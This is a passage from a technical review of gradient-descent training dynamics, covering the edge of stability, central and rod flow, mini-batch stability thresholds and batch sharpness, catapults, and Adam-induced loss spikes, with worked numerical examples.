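Cohen and colleagues then determine σ² from the observation that sharpness stays near 2/η. Only σ² = 2α/β, the square of the balance displacement, keeps it exactly there, and in the worked cycle this value is 0.01. With this value, the central flow becomes gradient flow with the component along ∇S removed, so it moves along the boundary of the stable region. If gradient flow would lower the sharpness by itself, σ² is zero and the path leaves the edge of stability.

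When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Cohen and colleagues determine Σ uniquely by requiring that no eigenvalue rise past 2/η, that the oscillation stay within the span of the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at the threshold, and that Σ be positive semidefinite.

The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it is experimental. In the vision network described earlier, a second eigenvalue joined the first at the threshold around step 3,600. The distance between the trained weights and the central flow stayed small throughout, while the distance to ordinary gradient flow kept growing. Later in the run, with three eigenvalues at the threshold, the oscillations looked erratic, but their smoothed variance along each direction closely matched the eigenvalues of Σ. Cohen and colleagues found similar agreement across a range of architectures and learning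 rates.

The predictions get worse as the learning rate grows. On some tasks, higher-order terms make the predicted Σ slightly wrong, and the error accumulates over a long run. A large loss spike can also push the weights away from the predicted path. These last two problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. The theory covers only full-batch training.

The central flow also separates a smoothed loss curve into two parts:

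average loss ≈ L(w) + tr(Σ)/η

The training loss has two parts. The first is the loss on the average path, which Cohen and colleagues prove never increases. The second is the extra loss from bouncing between the valley walls. Lowering the learning rate takes the network out of the unstable regime, and the bouncing dies down. Part of the drop in loss after a learning-rate cut may therefore come from reduced bouncing rather than faster learning.

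### Why some cycles fade and others persist

The central flow predicts the average path but not the self-stabilization cycles. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives both the flow and the cycles from a loss with a steep valley and a weak slope along its floor. If the slope has relative size ε, the weights cross the valley at every step, a cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and travel along the floor takes on the order of 1/ε. As ε goes to zero, the three time scales separate and gradient descent approaches the central flow. Berthier describes the result as a strongly supported conjecture, because the method matches terms of equal size without bounding the error.

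The calculation also gives the conditions for cycles to grow or shrink. In the worked cycle, |x| was 0.010 at the first crossing of the threshold and 0.005 at the second, so the next excursion would be larger. Berthier finds the same growth in a small example with a symmetric valley. Adding a cubic term ½ζx³ to the loss across the valley makes it lopsided, and the cycles shrink once ζ² exceeds 2/9. Cycles also shrink consistently in neural networks with one eigenvalue at the threshold, as in the lopsided case. Berthier does not establish which feature of the networks' loss is responsible.

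When two eigenvalues are at the threshold, the cycles generally cannot settle into a steady oscillation. A steady oscillation runs back and forth along a single line, so its covariance matrix has rank one, but holding two eigenvalues at the threshold usually requires rank two. The oscillation has to keep changing direction or size to produce the right average. Berthier checked this on a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Its fluctuations shrank while one eigenvalue was at the threshold, then grew and stayed larger after a second reached it. A loss curve that becomes rougher late in training may therefore reflect another eigenvalue reaching 2/η, even if the data and learning rate have not changed.

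Self-stabilization can also start too late. When Berthier removed a small sideways slope from the example, x shrank almost to zero during the stable phase. The sharpness then climbed far past the threshold before any oscillation became noticeable, and the correction was so large that training diverged. Berthier conjectures that the central flow holds only if there is some disturbance across the valley, such as noise, rounding error or a slight slope.

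*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) presents a model that keeps the cycles and does not impose a cap on the sharpness S. Its three differential equations describe the center of the oscillation, its direction and its size x. The center follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, the direction turns towards the top eigenvector, and x grows at a rate of S − 2/η. The plateau at 2/η then emerges from the equations. On a vision transformer trained at η = 0.02, the model reproduced the overshoot in sharpness and the loss spikes at the start of the edge of stability. It also suggests that keeping a small oscillation going at all times would remedy those spikes, because the correction would start sooner.

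Rod flow, an earlier model, treats two successive weight settings as the ends of a moving rod. Marion found that this model missed the first self-stabilization cycle. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, traced this to an error in the original equations, which they corrected. They also showed that rod flow averages only over the bounce from one step to the next, while central flow averages over whole cycles. So central flow can correctly predict where a run is heading without reproducing its individual spikes.

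### The output layer

The models so far treat the loss as a general function. *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, by Li, Wang and Li, instead looks for the part of the network that changes as the sharpness rises and falls. It divides each cycle into four phases:

1. The sharpness is below 2/η and rising, and the loss falls.
2. The sharpness is above 2/η and still rising, and the error along the top eigenvector grows exponentially.
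3. The sharpness is above 2/η but falling, and the loss may rise.
4. The sharpness is below 2/η again, and the loss drops quickly.

In experiments, the sharpness nearly always moved in the same direction as the norm of the output layer's weights. For squared error with labels of 1 and −1, let F be the vector of the network's outputs on the n training examples, Y the vector of labels and D = F − Y the vector of errors. Under gradient flow, the squared norm of the output weights changes at a rate of −(4/n) D·F. While the outputs are too small, D and F tend to have opposite signs, so the norm grows and the sharpness rises with it. Once oscillation makes D longer than Y, D·F must be positive, so the norm shrinks and the sharpness falls.

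Unlike self-stabilization alone, this account covers both the rise and the fall in sharpness. But its central premise, that the output norm and the sharpness move together, is an empirical observation with occasional exceptions. The researchers prove a version of it only for two-layer linear networks, under further assumptions.

### Exactly solvable cases and period doubling

In the two-weight network with output uv and loss ½(uv − 1)², a line of algebra shows the stabilizing effect without any approximation. Every pair with uv = 1 fits the target perfectly, and the sharpness there is u² + v², which is lowest when the weights are equal. If the current error is r = uv − 1, one step of gradient descent changes the imbalance between the weights as follows:

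u² − v² → (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²)

Gradient flow would leave the imbalance between the weights unchanged. Each finite step shrinks it as long as η|r| is below √2, and shrinks it faster when the error r is larger. An oscillating run therefore drifts towards equal weights and lower sharpness until the error is gone.

*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) surveys proofs of convergence for this loss and related ones. For the four-layer analogue (x²y² − 1)², for instance, the final sharpness is just below 2/η. These examples show that gradient descent can converge from the unstable side, but they do not reproduce the long plateau in real networks, where α keeps raising the sharpness again.

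A bounded oscillation does not always require the sharpness to fall. Consider the one-weight loss 1 − cos x, whose curvature is 1 at the minimum and lower on either side. At η = 2.1 the threshold is 0.952, so the minimum is unstable. Gradient descent started nearby moves away from it but does not diverge. It settles into alternating between about 0.54 and −0.54, where the loss is flatter. Mathematicians call the appearance of such a two-step cycle a flip bifurcation, or period doubling. In one dimension the new cycle is stable if

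3(L‴)² > L″L⁗

at the minimum, where L″, L‴ and L⁗ are the second, third and fourth derivatives of the loss. Adding a positive x⁴ term to a parabola makes the walls steeper and violates the condition.

Gan extends this to networks with a continuous set of perfect solutions. The weights settle into a two-step cycle across the set if a higher-dimensional version of the condition holds. They also drift along the set towards lower sharpness, as in self-stabilization. Gan proves that gradient descent started near a suitable solution, with η exactly at that solution's threshold, converges to a perfect solution. The proof again requires a unique top eigenvalue and covers only a neighborhood of the solutions, whereas networks often reach the edge of stability long before they fit the data. Early evidence suggests that fully connected networks satisfy the condition, but no theory explains why.

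Real networks rarely settle into an exact two-step cycle. Their weights nearly return to the same values after two steps, but the center of the oscillation keeps moving. At higher learning rates, the period of the cycle can double again. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes an analysis of a two-layer linear network in which repeated period doublings lead to chaos as the learning rate increases.

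### Why sharpness rises at all

Most of these accounts explain the plateau and take the rise as given.

Experiments by Lee and Lee suggest that the rise in sharpness and its ceiling have separate causes. When they rescaled the learning rate to account for how much each of their ten optimizers amplifies a steady gradient, the curves of sharpness against learning rate almost coincided until each optimizer reached its own threshold. The curves had different shapes for a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. So the choice of optimizer in these experiments determined the level at which sharpness stopped rising, while the architecture affected the shape of the curve below that level. They did not test optimizers such as Adam that rescale each weight's gradient.

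*The Origin of Edge of Stability* aims to explain why training reaches 2/η from any starting point. Let d be the change in the weights at one step and r a weighted average of the curvature along that step. The change in loss is then exactly

−(‖d‖²/2)(2/η − r)

The sum of ‖d‖²(2/η − r) over a run therefore equals twice the total drop in loss, which is finite because the loss cannot fall below zero. If the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit, the curvature r must come arbitrarily close to 2/η. For example, with η = 0.01 and a starting loss of 2, the squared step lengths can add up to at most 0.4 over the whole run if r never exceeds 190.

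The argument is exact and holds for any smooth loss, but this generality makes it a weak explanation of progressive sharpening. Gradient descent with η = 0.01 on a parabola of curvature 50 satisfies the same equation, and it converges with its curvature at 50 throughout because its squared step lengths have a finite sum. The result rules out a run that keeps moving indefinitely at low curvature, but it does not explain why a network's curvature increases or how fast.

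Explaining why sharpness rises requires looking at what the network learns. In the two-weight example, sharpness rose because small weights had to grow. If both weights start at 2 instead, the output is too large, so the weights shrink and gradient flow lowers the sharpness from 11 to 2. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in an exactly solvable model, where sufficiently small initial weights lead to sharpening on average and large ones to flattening. It also finds a separate cause in mini-batch training, where label noise that is stronger in some output directions than in others raises the sharpness even at vanishing learning rates. That effect disappears under full-batch gradient descent, so it cannot explain the original experiments.

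These results fit the dependence on depth and data that Yoo and colleagues derived, but they too come from models far simpler than practical networks. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), progressive sharpening has been proved for deep linear networks but has no quantitative explanation yet in realistic nonlinear ones. Given measured values of α and β, theory can predict how widely a network will oscillate at the edge of stability, but it cannot yet predict α from the architecture and data.

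## The stability threshold when training uses mini-batches

The sharpness plateau at 2/η is a result about full-batch training, as Cohen and colleagues noted in 2021. They left open how to define stability for SGD. With mini-batches, the sharpness usually settles below 2/η, and lower still with smaller batches. Much of the jaggedness in the loss curve is harmless noise, but some can come from an instability that does not show up in the full-batch Hessian.

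### Oscillation from noise alone

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, give a small example of the harmless kind. A single weight x has to fit two data points, 1 and −1, with losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)². Both losses have curvature 1, so gradient descent is stable for any learning rate below 2. The average loss is lowest at x = 0, but each SGD step uses one point at random and pulls x towards it:

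x ← (1 − η)x + η or x ← (1 − η)x − η

The weight therefore keeps fluctuating. The average of x² approaches η/(2 − η), which is about 0.05 at η = 0.1 and 1 at η = 1. A larger learning rate increases this average, but it stays finite for every η below 2. A loss curve can fluctuate indefinitely, and fluctuate more after the learning rate increases, even when training is stable.

### Mean-square stability

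In that example the two batches have the same curvature. Real batches differ, and the differences lower the safe learning rate. Suppose that each batch has the loss ½hx², where h varies from batch to batch. All the batches now share a minimum at zero, and each step multiplies x by 1 − ηh. Training is mean-square stable if the average of x², taken over all possible sequences of batches, stays bounded. If h has mean a and variance σ², each step multiplies that average by

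1 − 2ηa + η²(a² + σ²)

which is below 1 when

η < 2/(a + σ²/a)

Full-batch gradient descent sees only the mean curvature a, so its limit is 2/a. Variation between batches acts like an extra curvature of σ²/a.

*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair et al., 2026) uses an example with two equally likely batches, whose curvatures are 1 and 3. The mean curvature is 2 and the variance is 1, so the learning rate η must stay below 1 for full-batch training and below 0.8 for SGD. At η = 0.9, each full-batch step multiplies the parameter x by −0.8, and training converges. An SGD step multiplies x by 0.1 on the flat batch and by −1.7 on the sharp one. The average of the squared factors is 1.45, so the average of x² grows about 41-fold in ten steps.

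Nearly all of that growth comes from the one sequence in 1,024 in which every batch is the sharp one. In a typical run, x shrinks by a factor of about 0.41 per step. Meterez and colleagues distinguish mean-square stability from Lyapunov stability. Lyapunov stability requires only that the average of log |x| not grow without limit, so it describes typical runs. At η = 0.9, the example is Lyapunov stable but not mean-square stable. If gradient noise also keeps x away from zero, occasional streaks of sharp batches cause loss spikes in a run that otherwise looks settled.

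Changing the two curvatures to 0 and 4 leaves the mean at 2 but cuts the SGD limit to 0.5. Andreyev and Beneventano use a similar example to argue that no threshold based only on the full-batch Hessian can be right for SGD.

Larger batches average over more examples, so their curvatures vary less. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that reducing the batch size can only impair stability. With n examples and batches of size B, SGD has the same threshold as a procedure that takes a single-example step with probability

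p = (n − B)/(B(n − 1))

and a full-batch step otherwise. For 5,000 examples and batches of 50, p is only 2 per cent. Moderate batches can therefore be almost as stable as the full batch, unless the Hessians of individual examples vary a great deal.

This largely explains the low sharpness. Progressive sharpening raises the curvature until training becomes unstable, and with varying batches the instability begins while the full-batch sharpness is still below 2/η.

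### Batch sharpness

In a network, batch Hessians differ in direction as well as size, so a single variance no longer describes them. Andreyev and Beneventano looked for a number that settles at 2/η under SGD, as the sharpness does under gradient descent. Write g for the gradient of a mini-batch loss, H for the Hessian of that same loss and E for the average over batches. They define batch sharpness as

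E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

This is the curvature of each batch's loss along the step SGD would take on it, with more weight on batches with large gradients.

The experiments trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a residual network with squared error on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Over a range of learning rates and batch sizes, batch sharpness rose and then hovered near 2/η. The full-batch sharpness stopped rising at the same time, at a lower level for smaller batches. Runs on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, showed the same pattern. The average top eigenvalue of the batch Hessians was a less reliable indicator of the stability threshold. It settled anywhere between 2/η and 4/η depending on the batch size, because batch gradients do not align with the top eigenvector.

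Later work averages the ratio itself, E[gᵀHg/‖g‖²], so that every batch counts equally. Beneventano (2026) explains in *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple* how to estimate this average by drawing some batches, computing one gradient and one Hessian-vector product for each, and averaging the resulting ratios.

The two definitions can disagree. For the batches with curvatures 1 and 3, the original formula gives 2.8 and the later one gives 2. Mean-square stability in this example fails once 2/η drops below 2.5, so neither number is the exact limit. Andreyev and Beneventano also state a theorem that mini-batch gradients grow exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a margin proportional to η. But at η = 0.75 in this example, their formula gives 2.8, which is 0.13 above 2/η, and the average of x² still shrinks by 19 per cent per step. The evidence that batch sharpness is the limiting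 quantity is therefore mainly experimental, and their experiments covered only image classification with plain SGD.

### The stochastic sharpness gap

How far below 2/η does the full-batch sharpness settle? *SGD at the Edge of Stability* derives a formula for this stochastic sharpness gap by adding noise to the equations for self-stabilization. The symbols x, y, α and β keep their earlier meanings, so y is the sharpness minus 2/η and α is the strength of progressive sharpening. Each step now also adds a random kick:

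x → −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

where ζ is the gradient noise along the top eigenvector, with variance s². For the sharpness to hold steady on average, the mean of x² must still be 2α/β. But the noise adds η²s² to it at every step. The oscillation can keep the same size only if the factor 1 + ηy shrinks it in between, so y has to be negative:

y ≈ −ηβs²/(4α)

With the values from the earlier worked cycle (η = 0.01, α = 10, β = 2000) and a noise variance of 10, the average sharpness is 195 instead of 200.

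The experiments used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, squared error and η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. In a tanh network with two hidden layers, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The effect was much larger in a convolutional network, where the sharpness settled at about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. In the tanh network, the shortfall relative to full-batch training scaled as the batch size to the power −1.27. The formula predicts an exponent of −1, because the noise variance is inversely proportional to the batch size.

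The absolute size of the gap remains untested because α is hard to measure. The formula uses the value of α on the smooth path underneath the oscillation, and measurements at the oscillating weights were often negative. The same experiments also only loosely support batch sharpness. With batches of 100, it settled at about 183, which is 8 per cent below 2/η and lower than the full-batch sharpness of about 200. Andreyev and Beneventano generally found batch sharpness above the full-batch value.

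The two papers also give different causes for the lower sharpness. In the gap formula, gradient noise alone lowers the sharpness, even if every batch has the same Hessian. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD at batch size 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the examples, which changes the Hessian as well as the gradient, kept the sharpness well below 2/η, but adding Gaussian noise to the gradient did not. They conclude that the variation in Hessians is essential. However, their Gaussian noise was either equal in all directions or independent for each weight, so it may have been weaker than real batch noise along the top eigenvector. A fairer test would match the strength of real batch noise in that direction.

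### Momentum can lower the threshold

With full batches, momentum raises the stability threshold from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η, where β is now the momentum coefficient. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that momentum lowers the threshold when batches are small. They trained small image classifiers with squared error, mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. With large batches, batch sharpness settled near the full-batch threshold of 2(1 + β)/η. With batches of 16 or fewer, it settled near 2(1 − β)/η. At β = 0.9 these levels are 3.8/η and 0.2/η, a 19-fold difference. Intermediate batch sizes gave levels in between, and the researchers note that much practical CIFAR-10 training uses batch sizes in this intermediate range.

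For a single weight with random curvature, they derive the largest stable learning rate exactly:

1/η_max = a/(2(1 + β)) + σ²/(2a(1 − β))

Momentum shrinks the first term, which comes from the mean curvature. It enlarges the second, which comes from the variation between batches, because the velocity adds up the effects of about 1/(1 − β) successive batches. For the batches with curvatures 1 and 3, momentum of 0.9 raises the full-batch limit from 1 to 1.9 but lowers the SGD limit from 0.8 to about 0.33.

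When the variation dominates, stability depends on the effective step size, η/(1 − β). In one comparison at batch size 4, SGD with η = 0.01 and momentum SGD with η = 0.001 and β = 0.9, which have the same effective step size, settled at about the same full-batch sharpness, although their weights followed different paths. For small batches, raising the momentum without lowering the learning rate can therefore destabilize training.

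### Catapults

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, introduced the catapult to explain why some networks train well at learning rates that are too large for their initial curvature. Their simplest model has two layers of weights, u and v, each a vector of length n. Its output is f = u·v/√n, the target is zero and the loss is ½f². The curvature measure is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, which is similar to the sharpness in wide networks. One step of gradient descent gives, exactly,

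f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

If ηλ starts between 2 and 4, the output grows and changes sign at each step, as on a parabola that is too sharp. At first λ barely moves, because f²/n is tiny. Once f is large, λ falls quickly according to the second equation, and the output shrinks again when λ is far enough below 2/η.

For example, with n = 1,000 and η = 1, starting from λ = 2.5 and f = 1, the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 83 in eight steps and is below 0.1 by step 12. By then λ has fallen to about 1.28, well under the threshold of 2. This calculation has no noise, so a catapult does not require mini-batches.

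The initial curvature λ₀ divides learning rates into three ranges. Below 2/λ₀, the loss falls from the start and the curvature hardly changes. Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, a catapult occurs, and above 4/λ₀ training diverges. Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same ranges in practical networks trained with squared error, except that ReLU networks diverged only above about 12/λ₀. The rise in loss during the catapult took fewer than ten steps in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10.

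At the edge of stability, progressive sharpening brings the sharpness back to the threshold each time it falls. In the two-layer model, nothing raises λ again once it has dropped, so the instability ends after one excursion. Measuring curvature before and after a spike can therefore distinguish the two cases. In a catapult, the curvature starts clearly above the threshold and ends clearly below it, while in steady oscillation it stays close to the threshold.

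In mini-batch training, Andreyev and Beneventano saw occasional catapults in runs where batch sharpness was already hovering near 2/η. They attribute these to streaks of unusually sharp batches. Batch sharpness jumped, then fell below 2/η, and progressive sharpening resumed. Such a run can have repeated loss spikes at a constant learning rate.

### Plateaus and the restart test

A curvature measure that levels off near 2/η looks like evidence that instability is limiting training, but it can do so in a perfectly stable run. In the example with data points 1 and −1, take the full-batch curvature along the batch gradients and compare it with the full gradient:

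E[gᵀH̄g] / ‖∇L‖²

where H̄ is the full-batch Hessian. With the top and bottom averaged over a long run, the top is 2/(2 − η) and the bottom is η/(2 − η), so the ratio is exactly 2/η at every stable learning rate. Andreyev and Beneventano show that this ratio, which they call gradient-noise interaction, is close to 2/η whenever SGD oscillates, whatever the cause. In their networks it reached that level early, while batch sharpness was still rising.

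Plateaus at other levels are just as ambiguous. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, the sharpness of a convolutional network trained with cross-entropy peaked at about 85 to 105, below the threshold of 200. It then fell to the same level, between 14 and 18, for every batch size. The network had fitted its small training set, so a stability limit did not cause the low sharpness. But with squared error and small batches, a sharpness well below 2/η can mean that training is at its stability limit.

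The restart test separates these cases by changing the run. Beneventano describes the procedure:

1. Save a checkpoint during training.
2. Continue from it with the original settings, as a baseline.
3. Continue from the same checkpoint with a slightly larger learning rate or a slightly smaller batch.
4. Compare the two loss curves.

If the altered run has a catapult and the baseline does not, training was close to its stability limit. If the altered run only fluctuates slightly more, the oscillation was probably harmless noise.

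Andreyev and Beneventano changed the learning rate or batch size during training runs on 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. Raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size set off a catapult once batch sharpness had reached 2/η, but not earlier in training. Changing the batch size is the more informative test because it leaves the weights, full-batch loss and full-batch sharpness unchanged. The full-batch sharpness was below 2/η before and after the change, so it could not have predicted the catapult. Lowering the learning rate or increasing the batch size led to renewed progressive sharpening.

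Andreyev and colleagues repeated the test with momentum. At step 75,000 of a run with η = 0.004, β = 0.9 and batches of 16, they raised β to 0.95, raised η to 0.0067 or cut the batch size. Each change produced a loss spike, and batch sharpness then settled at a new level. But raising η to 0.0067 lowers the small-batch threshold from 50 to about 30, so even a network with batch sharpness of 35, well below the old threshold, could have become unstable. A smaller change would better test whether batch sharpness was already near the threshold.

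Changing only the learning rate also leaves the kind of instability unclear. The formula for η_max has a term for mean curvature and a term for variation between batches, and a larger η can exceed the limit whichever term dominates. A smaller batch increases only the variation term. Meterez and colleagues therefore varied learning rate and batch size together, multiplying each by factors from ¼ to 4. They started from checkpoints of a language model with 150 million weights and trained on a quadratic approximation of its loss, with Adam's divisors held fixed. They ran each combination with ten random orderings of the data and counted a run as divergent if its loss reached 100.

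The results pointed to instability from batch variation in models originally trained with small and medium batches, and to the ordinary full-batch threshold in those trained with batches of 1,024 sequences. These restarts test the local quadratic model, in which an unstable run diverges instead of recovering as it would in a catapult. The researchers also had to remove the most extreme 1 per cent of sequences, because otherwise a single large spike made nearly every setting diverge. Other work on language models defines the stochastic edge by a critical learning rate instead of batch sharpness.

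## Loss spikes caused by Adam's running averages

In full-batch gradient descent at a constant learning rate, a stable run can become unstable only if the loss surface becomes sharper. With Adam, training can become unstable even if the curvature of the loss never changes. Adam divides each weight's update by √v + ε, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. When gradients have been small for a while, v shrinks and Adam's steps grow relative to the gradient.

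### Adam's stability threshold

While Adam's divisors stay fixed, its stability depends on the preconditioned Hessian, which is the ordinary Hessian H rescaled by the diagonal matrix P of divisors:

P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

For a single weight with curvature a, this is just a/(√v + ε), so halving the divisor doubles the preconditioned curvature.

In the rescaled coordinates P^(1/2)θ, Adam is then the same as gradient descent with averaged momentum. The largest eigenvalue λ therefore has that method's threshold, which can be written as

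λ = (2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

At β₁ = 0.9, the momentum factor is 1.9/0.1 = 19, and the threshold is 38/η. The factor arises because gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel in a running average. If they alternate between g and −g, the average has size g(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), or one-nineteenth of g. The curvature can therefore be 19 times higher than without momentum before the steps become too large.

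### Full-batch Adam at the edge

Adam's divisors change at every step, so this threshold might not apply to it. Cohen and colleagues' 2022 paper on adaptive methods first tested a version with fixed divisors, taking v from the middle of one Adam run and training the same network from scratch with v held at those values. The largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, which they call the preconditioned sharpness, rose to 38/η and leveled off.

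When ordinary full-batch Adam trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the preconditioned sharpness also settled near the predicted threshold. This happened across a range of values for η, β₁ and β₂, including β₂ = 0.9, where the divisors change quickly. The result also held for a convolutional network, wide residual networks and several other adaptive optimizers. At extremely small learning rates, however, the preconditioned sharpness sometimes stayed below the threshold.

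Once training reached the edge of stability, the ordinary sharpness mostly stopped rising with fixed divisors but kept rising with Adam's changing divisors. Regis and Chewi (2026) explain the difference in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*. Under gradient descent, an oscillation can restore stability only by moving the weights to a flatter region, whereas under Adam the larger gradients it produces also raise the average v and enlarge the divisors. This average does not oscillate along with the weights, because squaring removes the gradient's sign.

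Cohen and colleagues saw both kinds of recovery in 200-step stretches of training. At a small learning rate, the divisors grew until the run was stable again, while the ordinary sharpness kept rising. At a larger learning rate, the ordinary sharpness also fell, much as in a catapult.

The divisors also tend to raise the preconditioned curvature when it is below the threshold, because gradients tend to shrink there and v decays. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, describe this as negative feedback and prove that it can hold Adam exactly at the threshold, even on a parabola. On the loss θ²/2, for example, Adam with β₁ = 0.9 can alternate forever between η/38 and −η/38. The squared gradient is then the same at every step, so v stays constant. If the feedback acts too late, however, it can produce a spike instead of a steady oscillation.

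### A spike on a parabola

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on the same loss, θ²/2, in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*. Its curvature is 1 everywhere, so gradient descent converges for any learning rate below 2. Adam's loss fell steadily at first and then jumped by many orders of magnitude, even at learning rates far below 2.

Ignoring ε, the preconditioned curvature here is 1/√v, so it reaches the threshold of 38/η when η/√v = 38. Bai and colleagues found that the loss began to spike when this ratio reached about 38, whatever the learning rate. With a smaller learning rate, √v has to fall further before the loss spikes.

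Two control experiments support this explanation. When Bai and colleagues set both η and ε to 0.001, the ratio η/(√v + ε) could not exceed 1, and the loss fell to about 10⁻³⁰⁰ without a spike. Rounding very small numbers therefore did not cause the original spikes. They also tried AdaGrad, an older optimizer that adds up squared gradients instead of averaging them, so its v cannot undergo the decay that destabilizes Adam.

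### The five stages

Bai and colleagues divide a spike into five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily, and the preconditioned curvature is below the threshold.
2. The gradients have become small, so v decays and the preconditioned curvature rises.
3. The preconditioned curvature crosses the threshold and the gradients start to grow, but v keeps decaying.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise v, which lowers the preconditioned curvature.
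5. The preconditioned curvature falls below the threshold, and the loss comes down.

The third stage is possible because v rises only when the current squared gradient is larger than v. On the parabola with β₁ = 0.9, the gradient typically shrinks by about 5 per cent per step during stable training, but with β₂ = 0.99, √v can shrink by at most 0.5 per cent per step. By the time √v has fallen to η/38, the gradient is therefore far smaller than √v and has to grow a great deal before it raises v.

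In one run with these settings, the preconditioned curvature crossed the threshold at step 782, but v did not start to rise until step 845. At the measured rate of decay, √v fell by another 27 per cent in those 63 steps, which took the preconditioned curvature about 37 per cent above the threshold.

A simpler case without momentum shows how the delay turns a weak instability into a spike. Suppose β₁ = 0, β₂ = 0.99, and the gradient is one ten-thousandth of √v when the preconditioned curvature crosses its threshold, which is now 2/η. The gradient grows only about sevenfold in the first 20 steps, but √v is still falling, so each step multiplies the gradient by more than the last. After about 44 steps, the gradient has grown roughly 8,000-fold and finally exceeds √v. By then the loss, which is proportional to the square of the gradient here, has grown more than 60-million-fold.

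A brief overshoot enlarges the oscillation far less. With β₁ = 0, five steps at 1 per cent above the threshold enlarge it by only about 10 per cent. If v responds at once, the growth stops there and the run continues with small oscillations. Bai and colleagues saw this with β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, where v followed the squared gradient closely. That run changed the decay rates of both averages, but they also trained a small network with β₁ fixed at 0 and varied only β₂. Larger values of β₂ produced taller spikes, and smaller values produced denser oscillations.

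Momentum raises the threshold but makes oscillations grow faster above it. At 10 per cent above the threshold, an oscillation grows by a factor of 1.2 per step in plain gradient descent and by about 1.8 with β₁ = 0.9. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is why the preconditioned sharpness tends to swing around the threshold in Adam but hovers slightly above it in optimizers without momentum.

Bai and colleagues prove that the five stages occur on the parabola when β₁ = 0, under conditions on β₂ and the starting point. They also show that gradually lowering the learning rate η does not always prevent the instability. If η falls as a power of the step number, with an exponent between −1 and 0, and β₂ is close enough to 1, training still crosses the threshold, because v can decay exponentially, which is faster than η falls. Both proofs leave out ε.

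### Curvature along the gradient

As under gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue can cross the threshold well before the loss rises. Bai and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that crosses the threshold when the spike begins. For gradient descent, a second-order expansion gives the change in loss over one step as

−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

which is positive when

gᵀHg/‖g‖² > 2/η

The left side is the curvature along the gradient. For Adam, H becomes the preconditioned matrix P⁻¹H multiplied by (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), a factor that keeps the threshold at 2/η.

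In a network with 1,000 hidden units trained on 200 examples, the largest preconditioned eigenvalue crossed the threshold at step 179. The curvature along the gradient crossed it at step 184, when the loss began to spike. A smaller network had seven spikes under Adam. Its largest eigenvalue exceeded the threshold at ten points in the run, but the loss spiked only when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded it. Measuring the curvature along the gradient also takes less computation, since it needs one Hessian-vector product instead of the several that power iteration needs.

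Weights with tiny gradients are one reason the largest eigenvalue can exceed the threshold without a loss spike. Fong and Yang give the extreme case of a weight whose gradient is always zero. Its v decays towards zero, so its preconditioned curvature can rise far above the threshold, but the weight never moves, so the loss is unaffected. In a residual network trained with β₁ = 0, they found that the largest eigenvalue was well above the threshold for long periods, while the curvature along the preconditioned gradient stayed close to the threshold.

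Their measure, which they call active curvature, differs slightly from the one that Bai and colleagues use. With β₁ = 0, Adam's step is −ηP⁻¹g, and the second-order condition for the loss to rise is

gᵀP⁻¹HP⁻¹g / gᵀP⁻¹g > 2/η

The two measures are equal if all the divisors are equal. Otherwise, one can be above the threshold for a rise in loss while the other is below it. For example, with η = 1, two weights might both have gradients of 1, with curvatures of 400 and 1 and divisors of 100 and 1, respectively. The measure of Bai and colleagues is then 2.5, above the threshold of 2, but active curvature is about 1.03 and the loss falls by 0.49. With momentum, the step no longer follows the current gradient, so neither formula gives an exact condition for the loss to rise.

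Bai and colleagues use the term "predictor", which overstates how well either measure forecasts a spike. Without momentum, the condition is derived directly from whether the next step will raise the loss, so it gives almost no advance warning. The largest eigenvalue gives an earlier warning but more false alarms, because a value near the threshold is also normal at the edge of stability. When Fong and Yang used full-batch training on networks as large as GPT-2 medium, a language model with a few hundred million weights, successive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions for long stretches while the loss kept falling.

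### Transformers and a lower β₂

Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with about ten million weights on 900,000 synthetic sequences, using β₂ = 0.999, and saw seven loss spikes. Before each spike, v for the embeddings and for some of the attention weights shrank by a factor of about 0.999 per step, the rate expected if new gradients add almost nothing to v.

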